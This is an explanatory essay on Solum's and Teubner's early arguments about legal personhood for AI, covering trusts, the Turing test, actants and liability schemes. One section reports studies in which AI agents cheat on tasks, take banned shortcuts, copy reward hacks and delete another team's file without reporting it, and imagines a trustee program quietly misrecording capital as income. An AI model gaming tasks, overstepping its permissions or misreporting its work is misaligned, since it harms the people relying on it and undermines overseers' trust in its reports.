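# Early legal-philosophical arguments on AI personhood: Solum (1992) and Teubner (2006)

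## What a legal person is and what the two authors asked

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as having rights and duties, such as a human being, a company or a state. Legal scholars began asking whether an artificial intelligence could be one long before any program was capable enough to make the question urgent. Two early arguments are Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) and Gunther Teubner's *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007), the lecture version of an article he first published in 2006. Solum, an American law professor, taught at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles when his essay came out and later moved to the University of Virginia. Teubner, a German lawyer and sociologist of law, was at the University of Frankfurt.

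Both essays bear on the practical problem of who is legally the party to a deal when a program arranges it. Suppose a program orders shares and a broker fills the order. On the ordinary view, whoever runs the program owns the shares and owes the price, and the program is just a tool, like a telephone. In a footnote, Solum imagines an AI that searches an online directory and picks a law firm by specialty and experience. If the firm takes the work, it isn't obvious who its client is. For Solum, whether the AI can be the client depends on whether the legal system treats it as a legal person.

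### Gray's definition

Solum takes the definition of a legal person from John Chipman Gray's *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909). Gray wrote that people often use "person" to mean a human being, but that in technical legal use it means "a subject of legal rights and duties". *Legal Personhood*, a recent book from Cambridge University Press, similarly reports that lawyers understand legal persons as beings that hold rights or duties, or at least have the capacity to hold rights, and neither definition mentions a body or a mind.

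On this definition, whether something is a legal person depends on whether the law can and should give it some set of rights and duties. Companies and human beings are both legal persons but have different sets, though the status usually carries the right to own property and the capacity to sue and be sued. Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), an essay both authors draw on, points out that a company has rights but cannot plead the Fifth Amendment, the American protection against self-incrimination. Similarly, a 1967 Supreme Court decision gave fifteen-year-olds certain rights in juvenile proceedings but not the vote. It would therefore not be a legal anomaly for an AI to have partial legal personhood, a status that carries some rights, duties or powers but not the full set.

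Gray himself was uneasy about stretching the word "person". He asked what the point was of putting a legal duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Even a company, in his view, consists of relations among people such as its shareholders and managers. He concluded that calling an entity a person is a fiction unless it has "intelligence" and "will".

Solum replies in part that rights for a temple or a tree have the obvious purpose of protecting it. Duties can have an obvious purpose too. If a tree were liable for the damage caused by a falling branch, somebody would have the tree trimmed. But people also dispute whether AI can have intelligence and will, and Solum built a thought experiment around each. The first, about an AI serving as a trustee, concerns intelligence in the sense of competence at complex tasks. The second, about an AI that claims nobody can own it,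 concerns will in the sense of consciousness and of having thoughts that are about something.

### Non-humans that have held the status

Whether or not Gray's doubt is justified, the law has often given rights and duties to things with no mind. Roman temples and medieval church buildings had legal rights. In maritime law, a court can proceed against the ship itself and find it "guilty". Stone recounts an American case of 1844 in which pirates had seized a ship and used it without the owners' knowledge. The United States condemned and sold the vessel. When the owners objected, Justice Story ruled against them because the proceeding was against the vessel, for an offence that the vessel had committed.

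Teubner begins with a trial in 1522, when the church court at Autun, in France, tried the rats of the diocese for eating the barley crop and appointed a jurist to defend them. The court could not settle how long the rats had to appear, and they won by default. More than two hundred animal trials are well recorded in Western Europe between the ninth century and the nineteenth. Most of the animals gained little from their trials, and some were burned at the stake, so these trials are better evidence that non-humans can bear legal duties than that they can hold rights.

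For ownership, the most useful precedent is an Indian case that Solum mentions in passing. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), with Lord Shaw giving the judgment, the Privy Council, the London body that heard final appeals from British India, considered a dispute over a Hindu family idol. The Mullicks of Calcutta took year-long turns worshipping it. One of them wanted to move it to his own house for his year, and a relative objected, citing a deed of 1888. A lawyer in the lower court had argued that the family's idols were personal property, which an earlier Mullick could have thrown into the river if he wished.

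Shaw would have none of this. A Hindu idol was a "juristic entity" with the power to sue and be sued, and its custodian looked after its interests much as a manager looks after the estate of an infant heir. The deed of 1888 had dedicated a building in trust for the idol, and Shaw accepted that the idol could receive such a gift in law. He sent the case back so that the idol could appear through a "disinterested next friend", a neutral representative whom the court would appoint. (Solum calls this person counsel, which is not quite the same thing.)

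So a non-human can benefit from property in its own right and go to court over it. In all of these cases, though, a custodian acts for the idol, directors act for the company, and a jurist acted for the rats. None of them is a precedent for the entity Solum had in mind, which makes its own decisions and contracts.

### Capacity, competence and trusts

Legal personhood is separate from moral personhood, which concerns the claims that individuals have on one another regardless of the law. Solum allows that the same considerations may bear on both, but neither status entails the other. American companies have constitutional rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, but it does not follow that anyone morally owes them the same things. Nor does a moral right automatically call for a legal one. The law sometimes gives one entity a status for the sake of another. Treating a fetus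 as a person, for example, might give its parents a right to sue for an injury to it. Someone can therefore argue that an AI should be able to hold shares without arguing that the AI matters morally.

This report also distinguishes legal capacity from practical competence throughout. Legal capacity is what the law allows an entity to do in its own name, such as hold title, make a contract or sue. Practical competence is whether the entity can do the job. An entity can have either one without the other. In 1858 a Virginia court struck down a will that let the testator's slaves choose between emancipation and public sale. The slaves were obviously competent to choose, but the court held that they had no legal capacity to do so because a slave was legally a thing. Conversely, the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a standard summary of American trust law, allows minors and insane persons to serve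 as trustees, although a court may remove one who cannot cope. Proof that a program invests better than any banker would therefore establish its competence but would not change its legal capacity.

Solum uses trusteeship as a test. In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who holds title to it and must manage it for a beneficiary. If a grandmother puts shares in trust for her grandson and names a bank as trustee, she is the settlor, the boy is the beneficiary, and the bank is the legal owner of the shares. But the bank cannot treat the shares as its own money. It has to follow the terms the grandmother set, and the boy can sue if it doesn't.

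A trustee, by definition, holds title to the trust property. An adviser who makes every decision about someone else's account but owns none of it is not a trustee. A trustee also makes contracts to buy and sell investments, pay people for services and engage a lawyer when a beneficiary sues. Solum adds that it might need to hire a private detective if a beneficiary's cheques keep coming back unopened. If the law doesn't let a program do any of this in its own name, somebody else is the trustee and the program is that person's instrument. Asking whether an AI could be a trustee therefore means asking whether it could both own property and make contracts, in a job that people already understand.

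### The Turing test and the Chinese Room

In 1992 the debate about machine intelligence centered largely on two older thought experiments, and Solum's essay is partly an answer to them. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine without knowing which is which. The questions can be about anything, and both try to convince the questioner that they are the human. The machine passes if it fools a series of questioners about as often as the human convinces them of the truth, or roughly half the time. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which nobody knew how to settle, with one that people could test.

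The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with a rule book in English. When slips of Chinese writing come in, the person looks up the characters by their shapes and sends out the characters the rules prescribe. The people outside are convinced that they are corresponding with someone who understands Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer program likewise responds only to the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, so its answers, however good, don't prove that it understands. It lacks what philosophers call intentionality, the quality by which a thought is about something.

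Solum objects that neither Turing's test nor Searle's Chinese Room has a practical consequence. Turing borrowed a parlour game whose result leaves no one better or worse off, and this invited further thought experiments, like Searle's, that were even more remote from practice. A legal question does have a consequence, because a court must decide whether to appoint the AI as trustee. One can then ask what difference its alleged lack of understanding would make to that decision, which Solum calls asking for the "cash value" of the philosophical claims. The person in Searle's room does the job perfectly well without understanding Chinese, so Solum thinks the Chinese Room is irrelevant to whether an AI could carry out the terms of a trust, though perhaps not to whether it deserves rights for its own sake.

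A second, more contestable reason to turn to the law is that, in Solum's view, it contains practical judgments that people have tested in public over a long time. But he warns against inferring a moral answer from a legal one. A rule can survive for centuries and still be wrong, as the slave cases show.

### Stone's trees and the two questions

Solum had a model for putting a philosophical dispute into legal form in Christopher Stone's 1972 essay "Should Trees Have Standing?" Peter Burdon, in *The Rights of Nature* (2010), traces the essay to the last minutes of an introductory property law lecture at the University of Southern California, in which Stone was telling students how property had changed with society. Stone seriously proposed that the law give rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. Justice William O. Douglas cited the essay the same year in a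 Supreme Court dissent, where he argued that a threatened valley should be able to sue for its own preservation.

Stone argued that every extension of rights to a new kind of holder, including children, women, slaves and corporations, had seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. This is a reason to distrust one's first reaction to the next proposal, but little more, since some proposals sound odd because they are bad. The essay's account of what holding a right involves is more useful. A public authority must be prepared to review actions that threaten the right, and Stone added three further conditions: the holder can bring legal actions at its own behest, the court must take injury to the holder itself into account, and the relief must benefit the holder.

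Under the common law of the time, a polluted stream met none of the three. Stone imagined a factory that does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, while the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000 between them. The factory may find it cheaper to pay the $3,000 and keep polluting, and none of the money goes to repair the stream. Stone proposed that a court appoint a guardian to speak for the stream, as courts do for people who can no longer manage their own affairs. He rejected the objection that streams cannot speak, because companies, states and infants cannot speak either, and lawyers speak for them.

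Stone suggested in a footnote that readers might extend the analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". As far as Solum knew, this was the first time a legal thinker had raised the subject. The analysis only partly fits computers, however, because it was made for things like streams, which need protection and can have all the rights Stone proposed without ever making a decision. A program that buys shares has to be able to act, and a guardian does not help it do that.

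Solum and Teubner both start from this point but take different approaches. Solum asks what an AI would have to be able to do. Before the law makes an AI a trustee, for example, the first question is whether it is competent to run the trust. Solum stated clearly that no program in 1992 came close to justifying a serious judicial inquiry. His argument is conditional throughout, asking whether there would still be a good reason to refuse a program legal personhood if it had certain abilities.

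Teubner asks what makes a society treat anything as an actor. In his view, Stone's trees and information technology both weakened the modern belief that only human individuals can act. His subtitle names both animals and electronic agents, which are programs that start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each one. Drawing on the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Bruno Latour, he argues that an entity becomes an actor when others attribute acts and rights to it, not because it has a mind, a soul or any other inner property. If a representative speaks for the entity in court, the actor is still the entity rather than the representative, so trees whose guardian goes to court are already actors.

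The two still have much in common. Teubner cites Solum as having argued for partial legal personhood, and he too thinks the law can grant status in degrees, from mere interests through partial rights to full ones. But they would look for different evidence. Solum would ask how well the program that has just ordered the shares copes with unexpected events, such as the closing of the stock exchange, while Teubner would ask how the broker deals with the program.

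## Solum's thought experiments: an AI trustee and an AI that claims it cannot be owned

Solum's first scenario tests whether an AI could do a trustee's job, whatever its inner life. In an invented example, a man leaves $1 million in listed shares to a trustee, who must pay the income to his widow for life and then hand the capital to her children. If the shares yield 3%, she receives $30,000 a year.

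### From assistant to trustee

Solum imagined programs taking over trusts like this in three stages. In the first, the program assists a human trustee. It places the share orders, pays the widow, files the tax return and, once notified of her death, transfers the capital to the children. The human still decides how to invest and checks the program's work.

By the second stage, programs invest better than people, and settlors instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice. The human trustee signs papers, collects a fee and looks after thousands of trusts, spending almost no time on any of them. A trustee normally may not delegate the running of a trust, but Solum thought this arrangement would probably be lawful because a settlor can waive the rule and because the trustee is using an instrument, not delegating to another person.

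The third stage begins when a settlor leaves out the human trustee, and the program itself holds title to the $1 million. Solum provisionally assumed that a company would own the program's hardware and software. Being owned need not stop the program from owning things, since companies are owned by shareholders and can still serve as trustees.

Only this last step changes anything legally, although the second stage already provides most of the practical benefit. The remaining benefits are saving the human trustee's fee and protecting against a human who embezzles or overrules good advice.

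### Who answers for a bad trustee

Suppose a bug makes the program buy and sell the widow's shares repeatedly, costing the trust $100,000 in brokers' fees. A careless human trustee would owe the trust that money, but the program has no money of its own. Solum answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. The trust would get its $100,000 back, and compensation is the main purpose of liability for negligence.

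Solum's suggestion that the program could buy insurance looks circular, because an insurance policy is a contract and the program's capacity to make contracts is in dispute. But it does answer the objection that a program could never make good a loss even if the law gave it legal capacity, since with that capacity it could insure. This removes an obstacle to granting the capacity but gives no reason to grant it, and the company that owns the program could take out the policy instead. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that a wrongdoer can pay damages only if it can own property. If a central fund paid instead, he argues, the AI's personality would be "a mere formality".

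Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and here the objection is harder to meet. A human trustee who empties the trust can go to prison. The program can't, and Solum acknowledged that the law can punish every legal person now allowed to be a trustee. He therefore went through the reasons for punishing anyone:

- **Deterrence.** The program he imagined is incapable of stealing, so there is nothing to deter. If anything, this is a reason to prefer it to a human.
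- **Desert.** It hardly makes sense to say that a trust-management program deserves to suffer. One could conclude that the theory gives a clear answer, which is to leave the program unpunished.
- **Education.** Punishing a dishonest trustee tells everyone that the office is a serious one. Solum doubted that anyone would learn this from seeing a program switched off.

Solum admitted that a deep problem remained, because our idea of a competent person is tied to our ideas of responsibility and desert. But companies raise the same puzzle, and courts convict them. Trustees have not always been exposed to punishment either. Under the old common law, a trustee who took the trust's money was not guilty of larceny, because the trustee already had title to it.

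*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a 2016 reassessment of Solum's essay, suggests that the worry about punishment may be needlessly human-centred, because people can correct, isolate or delete a program directly. Chesterman adds that the state can recall a faulty product without first granting it legal personhood. These measures might protect future beneficiaries, but they would not return the money the widow has already lost.

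### Can the program steal?

Solum's reply on deterrence depends on the program being unable to steal. He qualified this assumption in footnote 57, where he allowed that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. For example, a trustee program might discover that other AIs have inside information and break the securities laws by using it. He set this possibility aside because he had stipulated that his program was built to achieve the purposes of the trust.

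Nobody can safely assume that about current systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that the margins of error are wide. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

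Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests, which did not instruct any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests, and most would not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong.

The closest match to Solum's footnote is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments on how agents influence one another, with 20,111 agents in total. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent cheat, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A rejection is not a punishment, but this result is discouraging for the idea that punishing one program would educate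 the others.

Cheating on a task could come close to robbing a widow. A program told to produce $30,000 in a year of poor dividends might quietly sell some shares and record the proceeds as income. The widow would be content and the accounts would look fine, but the children would have lost part of their capital. Nobody knows whether these rates would carry over to trusts, but if the lowest did, a program running 10,000 trusts would mishandle about 80.

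So the deterrence reply fails for current systems, in exactly the cases that insurance may not cover. Critics of AI personhood have focused on this gap. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Opponents objected that an electronic person might have nothing to pay with, and that people would use it to shield themselves from liability.

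One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts refused to make the member states pay them. Courts sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, but an autonomous program may have nobody controlling it.

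This objection applies less to Solum's trustee than to a free-standing robot, because the trustee carries insurance and has an identifiable owner. Deliberate wrongdoing is still a gap, but a legislature could close it by letting a program hold title only if its owner is responsible for whatever it does. The owner's responsibility would then protect the widow, and the program's personality would add little.

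### Does the program have judgment?

The other main objection is that following rules, however elaborate, is not the same as exercising judgment. Solum tested this objection on three tasks, beginning with an example from the Restatement (Second) of Trusts. A settlor directs the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, a revolution follows, and the new regime repudiates the bonds. A court will tell the trustee to stop buying them, but Solum suggested that a program might continue because the price had fallen.

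The widow's trust would face the same problem if its terms allowed only shares on the New York Stock Exchange and the exchange closed. The settlor could permit other exchanges but could not anticipate everything. The terms could also provide for a new trustee when the program can no longer carry them out, but the program would have to recognise when that happens. A full solution requires a program that can tell which facts matter in a situation nobody foresaw. Philosophers and AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and in 1992 Solum did not expect it to be solved soon.

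A trustee must also be impartial between beneficiaries. The widow falls ill and asks the trustee to move into shares that yield 6%, which would double her income to $60,000. If the existing shares would have grown by 4% a year and the new ones would not grow at all, the children would inherit $1 million after fifteen years instead of $1.8 million. There is no formula for how much growth to give up because of her illness. Solum suggested that the terms of the trust could rule out such requests, or that programs could handle only trusts with a single beneficiary. He also noted that courts usually let a trustee's decision stand if the trustee made it in good faith. This lowers the standard of wisdom the program has to meet, but a court would have to decide what good faith means for a program, which raises again the questions about its inner life that Solum hoped to avoid.

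Finally, suppose the widow sues for $20,000 she says the trust owes her. Her lawyers offer to settle for $12,000, and a trial would cost $30,000. Someone has to decide whether to accept, and whether the trust's own lawyers are running up the bill. Solum warned against romanticising humans, who often decide such things badly. The program could rely on its lawyers' advice, or a human could take over until the case ended. He also considered a trust that terminates automatically when anyone sues, but conceded that the beneficiaries could then never enforce their rights.

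### The all-or-nothing rule

These workarounds might be enough for a simple trust, but as Solum read the law, anyone with the legal capacity to be trustee of the simplest trust also has the capacity to be trustee of the most complex. His evidence was that he had found no authority for a trustee of limited purpose. The law could therefore admit AIs as trustees only if some of them could cope with novelty, fairness and litigation in general. This rule is stricter for programs than for people, who have the legal capacity whether or not they could run a complex trust.

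Solum thought that an AI able to pass the Turing test would more than meet the requirement. A questioner could always ask about the Russian bonds, and the answers would soon reveal whether a program lacked human-level judgment. He cited an estimate by the inventor Raymond Kurzweil that an AI would pass the test between 2020 and 2070.

Kurzweil's window has turned out to be about right. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real human 73% of the time. In a Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right at the end of 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. But in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one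 participant mistook the model for a human, though that experiment is now nearly two years old.

However, short conversations with strangers reveal little about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. More relevant evidence is that any leading model can now explain why a trustee should stop buying repudiated bonds, set out both sides of the widow's request and estimate whether a lawsuit is worth fighting. A trustee also has to notice such problems without being asked, and then act properly. The agent that deleted another team's file was able to free up space, but it did so improperly. Solum worried that a program might not recognize that the bonds were worthless and took its honesty for granted, but honesty is the bigger doubt with current models.

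### The limited-purpose trustee

Solum was willing to consider changing the all-or-nothing rule. The law could create a limited-purpose trustee to run only simple trusts that call for little discretion. This could save money and reduce the risk of theft, but he insisted on a procedure for unexpected trouble, such as a lawsuit, so that the beneficiary would not be left without help.

Solum considered two versions of the claim that a human who stands by for such emergencies is the real trustee. The first holds that discretion is the essence of trusteeship. He dismissed it because legal concepts have no essence apart from the purposes people use them for. The second holds that, in practice, someone has to make the discretionary decisions. But a program might run thousands of trusts and call on a human in only a few, or in none. It would be strange to say that the real trustee of the others was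 an unidentified person who had never had any contact with them. If a human did step in, people would naturally say that the AI had been the trustee until then.

Solum compared this with a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee on the understanding that a lawyer will take over if there is litigation. If there is never any litigation, nobody would say that the lawyer was the real trustee. The comparison is persuasive for a backup who is rarely needed. A human who must approve every important decision is a harder case, but existing law supports Solum's position even there. In a 1939 Kentucky case, the trustee needed an adviser's consent for certain decisions, and the court treated the adviser, whom the settlor had appointed, as only an assistant to the trustee.

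### An AI sues for its freedom

The second scenario is set further in the future, when AIs manage factories, write best-selling romances and deal with people every day. One claims that nobody can own it because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States, and a lawyer sues its owner. The AI's competence alone cannot decide this case. Solum also set aside the argument that free AIs might be more useful to people, because he wanted to know whether the law should protect an AI for its own sake.

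The owner would naturally argue that the AI lacks something essential to a person. Solum rejected one version of this argument, that the AI has no soul, because courts in a society of many faiths should not base decisions on theology. He gave similar replies to the objections that an AI lacks consciousness, intentionality, feelings or free will. Nobody has proved that a computer cannot have these qualities, and people infer them in one another from behaviour. If people came to have good practical reasons to treat AIs as having them too, a court would be unlikely to give much weight to the argument that the qualities weren't real.

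Solum imagined how the dispute over consciousness would go at trial. The AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer calls it a zombie, a machine that acts as if it were aware but has no experience. The AI's lawyer answers that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either. Solum thought a jury could decide for either side and that the jurors' own dealings with AIs would influence them. He accepted a presumption against the AI, because as far as anyone knows only brains have produced consciousness, but he thought the AI's behaviour would count against that presumption.

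Solum expected judges to have little patience for the philosophical debate over intentionality, the quality that Searle's Chinese Room was meant to show computers lack. Nobody thinks that a thermostat has beliefs, but passengers would readily say that the AI driving their car knows the short cuts. Feelings might depend on hormones that no computer has, but that is a matter for research. An AI's actions would have causes, but so do human actions. Solum thought the most plausible view of free will was that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, as an AI's action might. He imagined a controller with a red button marked "Obey" that could override an AI's will. An AI fitted with one would have lost something important, but so would a person with a similar device in the brain, and the possibility of such devices doesn't show that AIs or people without them lack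 free will.

A critic can object that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated earthquake is not an earthquake. Solum replied that an AI can take a person's place in the world, for instance by running a trust, whereas nobody can ride a real surfboard on a simulated wave. But he conceded that behaviour is only rebuttable evidence of consciousness, because science might one day explain how brains produce consciousness and show that a particular AI had only the outward signs. This concession has become more important since 1992. Solum remarked that it would be easy to write a program that demanded its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, and GPT-4.5 has since passed for human when instructed to do so. What an AI says about itself is therefore weak evidence, and there is still no agreed theory of consciousness to check it against.

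The owner can also argue that makers own what they make. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people own their labour and therefore its products, and AIs are products of labour. But the same argument would make children the property of their parents. Robert Filmer, whom Locke was attacking, had argued that Adam had absolute authority over his children because he fathered them. Locke replied that God, not the father, gives children life. He added that anyone who really could build a living creature might have "some pretence to destroy his own Workmanship", which seems to favour the owner of an AI.

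Solum responded that most people reject the ownership of children even if they believe that parents make them. It shouldn't matter that an AI is artificial, because a human being whom scientists had assembled from raw chemicals would not be a slave either. So the fact that an AI was made doesn't decide whether it can be owned, and the court must still ask whether it is a person. Even if the makers owned it at first, they could free it, and it might have some rights until then.

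Freedom from ownership would not by itself give the AI the capacity to hold shares or sign contracts, and the trustee program could have that capacity while a company owned it. Solum did not say how the lawsuit should end. He thought existing theories of personhood were not good enough to decide such a case in advance, and that an answer would have to wait until life with AIs made the question urgent. By then, he added, daily encounters with AIs might have changed people's views on how to answer it.

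## Teubner's social theory: how software becomes an actor

Teubner uses the trial of the rats at Autun to show that societies differ in what they count as an actor. Medieval law dealt with gods, ancestors' spirits, trees, holy shrines and anything else that people thought could communicate and therefore deceive. After the scientific revolution the list shrank until only the human individual seemed a plausible actor, and many economists now regard even a company as a bundle of contracts between individuals. He thinks the list changes with how a society is organised, not with the progress of science. Societies have also excluded some human beings, including slaves and women. In the early twentieth century labour unions were politically powerful but lacked the legal personality that the companies they opposed had.

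The unions support Teubner's point better than the rats do. The law could recognise unions without anyone discovering anything new about them, whereas better knowledge of animals is surely part of the reason courts stopped summoning them.

Teubner argues that treating a non-human as a person is a way of coping with uncertainty about it. He disagrees with Luhmann and sees no compelling reason to reserve this treatment for human beings and organisations. He also disagrees with Latour, arguing that new actors enter separate spheres of society rather than a single community. These spheres include the economy, politics and the law, each with its own conditions for entry.

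### Why people personify

Suppose a hotel uses a program to buy furniture and a furniture maker uses another to sell it. The two programs exchange offers and settle on 100 chairs at €80 each. Nobody at either company sees the deal until it is done.

It is easier to start with a version in which the maker's sales manager bargains with the hotel's program herself. She can't see how it works, and according to Teubner she will usually make three presumptions about it:

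- **Black box.** She stops trying to work out what happens inside the program and watches how it responds to her. If she asks for €90 and it offers €70, she has learned something.
- **Double contingency.** She assumes that the program chooses, and that its choice depends on what it expects her to do, just as hers depends on what she expects of it. She therefore keeps her lowest price to herself.
- **Addressability.** She treats the program as someone she can talk to, with aims of its own and some ability to understand her.

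He calls these presumptions fictions. She learns nothing from them about how the program works, but they let her ask how it will react to €85 instead of what causes its offers. She can't answer the second question, but she can answer the first by proposing €85. People play chess against a computer in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a similar idea, the "intentional stance", but he was concerned with predicting rational behaviour, and personification can guide the manager even if the other side is not rational.

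This explains well why she would bargain with the program as if it were a person. It is a weaker argument for giving the program a legal status because, as Teubner acknowledges, personification is only one way of reducing uncertainty. She could also insist on a fixed price list or ask the hotel to confirm every order.

When two programs bargain with each other, no human faces a black box, so in Teubner's theory the surrounding social system makes the presumptions instead. In the chair sale, that system would be the practices of the furniture trade and of the accountants and lawyers who later record that the hotel's program accepted an offer.

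### Luhmann's chain of messages

The idea that social practice creates actors comes from Luhmann, who applied it to organisations. On his account a company is a chain of communications rather than a group of people. A hotel company, for example, consists of its orders, minutes, invoices and emails. Such a chain becomes an actor when some of the messages are about the company itself, so that it has a self-description, and people attribute particular messages to the company as its acts. When a purchasing manager signs an order for chairs, the seller says that the hotel has bought them. The hotel still owes the money even if the manager leaves and all the shareholders sell their shares.

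Luhmann limited actors to human beings and social systems, so a company could be an actor without being a group of people, but a program could not. He thought artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning, which is close to Searle's conclusion from the Chinese Room. Organisations also had a long record of successful collective action that justified treating them as persons, while rats and computers did not.

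Teubner calls these good reasons, and he lowers the requirement for being an actor rather than arguing that computers form meaning. People were already making contracts with machines, and the ecological crisis had made political choices so uncertain that he thought it worth experimenting with other kinds of actor. He turned to Latour for this.

### Actants and hybrids

An actant, in Latour's sense, is a non-human that counts as acting because it resists people and responds in ways they cannot predict from existing knowledge. It needs no empathy, self-reflection or understanding. Of the three presumptions, only double contingency is still required. Latour seems to apply the idea to natural objects of all kinds, but Teubner suggests that interaction succeeds only with things that can handle a rudimentary kind of meaning, so that people can question them and use the answers. In practice he means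 adaptable software and domesticated animals, not objects such as rocks.

Whether such an exchange is communication depends on the definition. Luhmann's has three elements: information, an utterance that conveys it, and understanding. Teubner requires only that people can take the program's output as an utterance with some information in it and carry on from there. He compares this to prayer, which can continue as communication whatever God's "reality status". If the hotel's program sends "accepted at €80", the maker can take this as a message and start packing chairs. This standard is low enough that a ticket machine's display might meet it, so much depends on the restriction to adaptable software.

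Many situations call for more than an actant can offer. For these, Teubner uses Latour's second idea, the hybrid, an association of humans and non-humans that pools their abilities. The hotel's manager sets a budget and describes the dining room, and the program finds the supplier and the price. The manager then acts for the association, much as a director acts for a company.

One objection is that this brings back the human actor under another name. Teubner replies that the non-human member changes what the people do, so the hybrid has preferences that belong to neither. This is plausible in the chair example, because the manager would never have found this supplier without the program, which would not have looked for one without the manager's brief. Teubner also claims that a hybrid comes to perceive itself as a living entity, but the comparison with companies does little to support that.

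The sale of the chairs can therefore be described in three ways. If the programs are tools, two companies used them to make a contract. If they are actants, the programs made the contract on the companies' behalf. If they are parts of hybrids, two associations of staff and software made it.

The hotel owns the chairs and owes the €8,000 under either of the first two descriptions. In footnote 40 of his lecture, Teubner writes that computers are "of course" not parties to the contracts, and that the question is whether they act as agents, or something like agents, for a human principal. Only the third description could change who owns the chairs, and he does not say how. He discusses property mainly as a device that hides the machine's role, because the law can attribute whatever a machine does to its owner. He never asks whether a program could own property.

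### Markets, politics and graded status

Latour imagined a single collective that would debate which new actors to admit. Teubner saw little evidence that such a forum existed or was likely to. In his account, what counts as an actor differs from one sphere of society to another. People in a market want to know an actor's preferences, while people in a court want to know which of its interests the law protects. Suppliers could study the preferences of the hotel's program and design offers to suit them while their lawyers still treated the hotel as the customer, and the program would have no vote. Teubner expected software to enter some markets and perhaps the courtroom as an actor, but probably not politics, let alone morality or religion.

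A program's success in business therefore does not by itself give it legal status. The law has to decide that by its own criteria. Because the law can grant status in degrees, it could allow the program to make furniture contracts for the hotel and nothing else.

The reasons for granting a status also differ between animals and software, even when the legal technique is the same. Animal rights are defensive because they bring animals into human society to protect them from it. Giving legal personality to software creates what Teubner calls "aggressive new action centers", and he thinks society then needs protection. He ends by asking whether people will be able to regain control of the transactions that electronic agents run. In *My Numerous Detours*, Teubner (2024) supports a proposal by the lawyer Malte Gruber that reflects both sides of this contrast. The law would create new holders of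 rights for endangered ecosystems and new collectives liable for the dangers to them.

This makes it slightly surprising that the lecture enlists Solum for partial personhood, because Solum's second scenario is about protecting an AI for its own sake. Sixteen years later, Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, listed the same essay among works that treat algorithms as self-interested "e-persons" and make them directly liable. (Anna Beckers is a professor of private law at Maastricht.)

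The earlier reading is more accurate. Solum's limited-purpose trustee has a partial status and serves a beneficiary rather than itself. But it would hold title and make contracts in its own name, which is much more than the agent in footnote 40 can do. Solum did consider making the program liable, but the only self-interested AI in the essay is the one that sues for its freedom. Even so, he was exploring partial personhood rather than proposing it as a reform.

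### A status for each risk

Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, applied the theory to private law and identified three risks, each calling for a different legal status. He and Beckers turned this into a scheme of liability in a book of 2021 and in their 2023 article. The scheme is as follows:

| Risk | Legal status of the software | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: a program makes its own decisions for a user | Limited legal personhood, as the user's agent | The user |
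| Association: nobody can separate the program's contribution from the people's | Member of a human-machine association | The producer first, who can then recover shares from the others involved |
| Network: many programs interact without human involvement | Part of a risk pool | A fund that the industry finances |

Beckers and Teubner illustrate the first risk with a real lawsuit, in which Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued an investment broker for $23 million over a trading computer called K1 that had lost more than $20 million in February 2018. They would hold the broker liable for K1's wrongful decisions even if the broker had been careful. For the third risk, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs on the American markets reinforced one another's moves. The fund would pay only where the programs had together broken a legal rule, so if a hundred purchasing programs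 merely bid up the price of chairs, the hotel would have no claim.

The first status matters most for contracts. In a blog post, Teubner (2019) proposed a test for when a program is autonomous enough to have it. The program must choose between alternatives by balancing several criteria, and its programmer must be unable to predict the choice or explain it afterwards. The hotel's program probably qualifies if it weighs price against quality and delivery date and nobody can say why it picked this maker. It would then make the legal declaration itself, but in the hotel's name. Most German lawyers say that the hotel alone makes the declaration. Teubner considers this an untenable fiction when nobody at the hotel controlled the decision.

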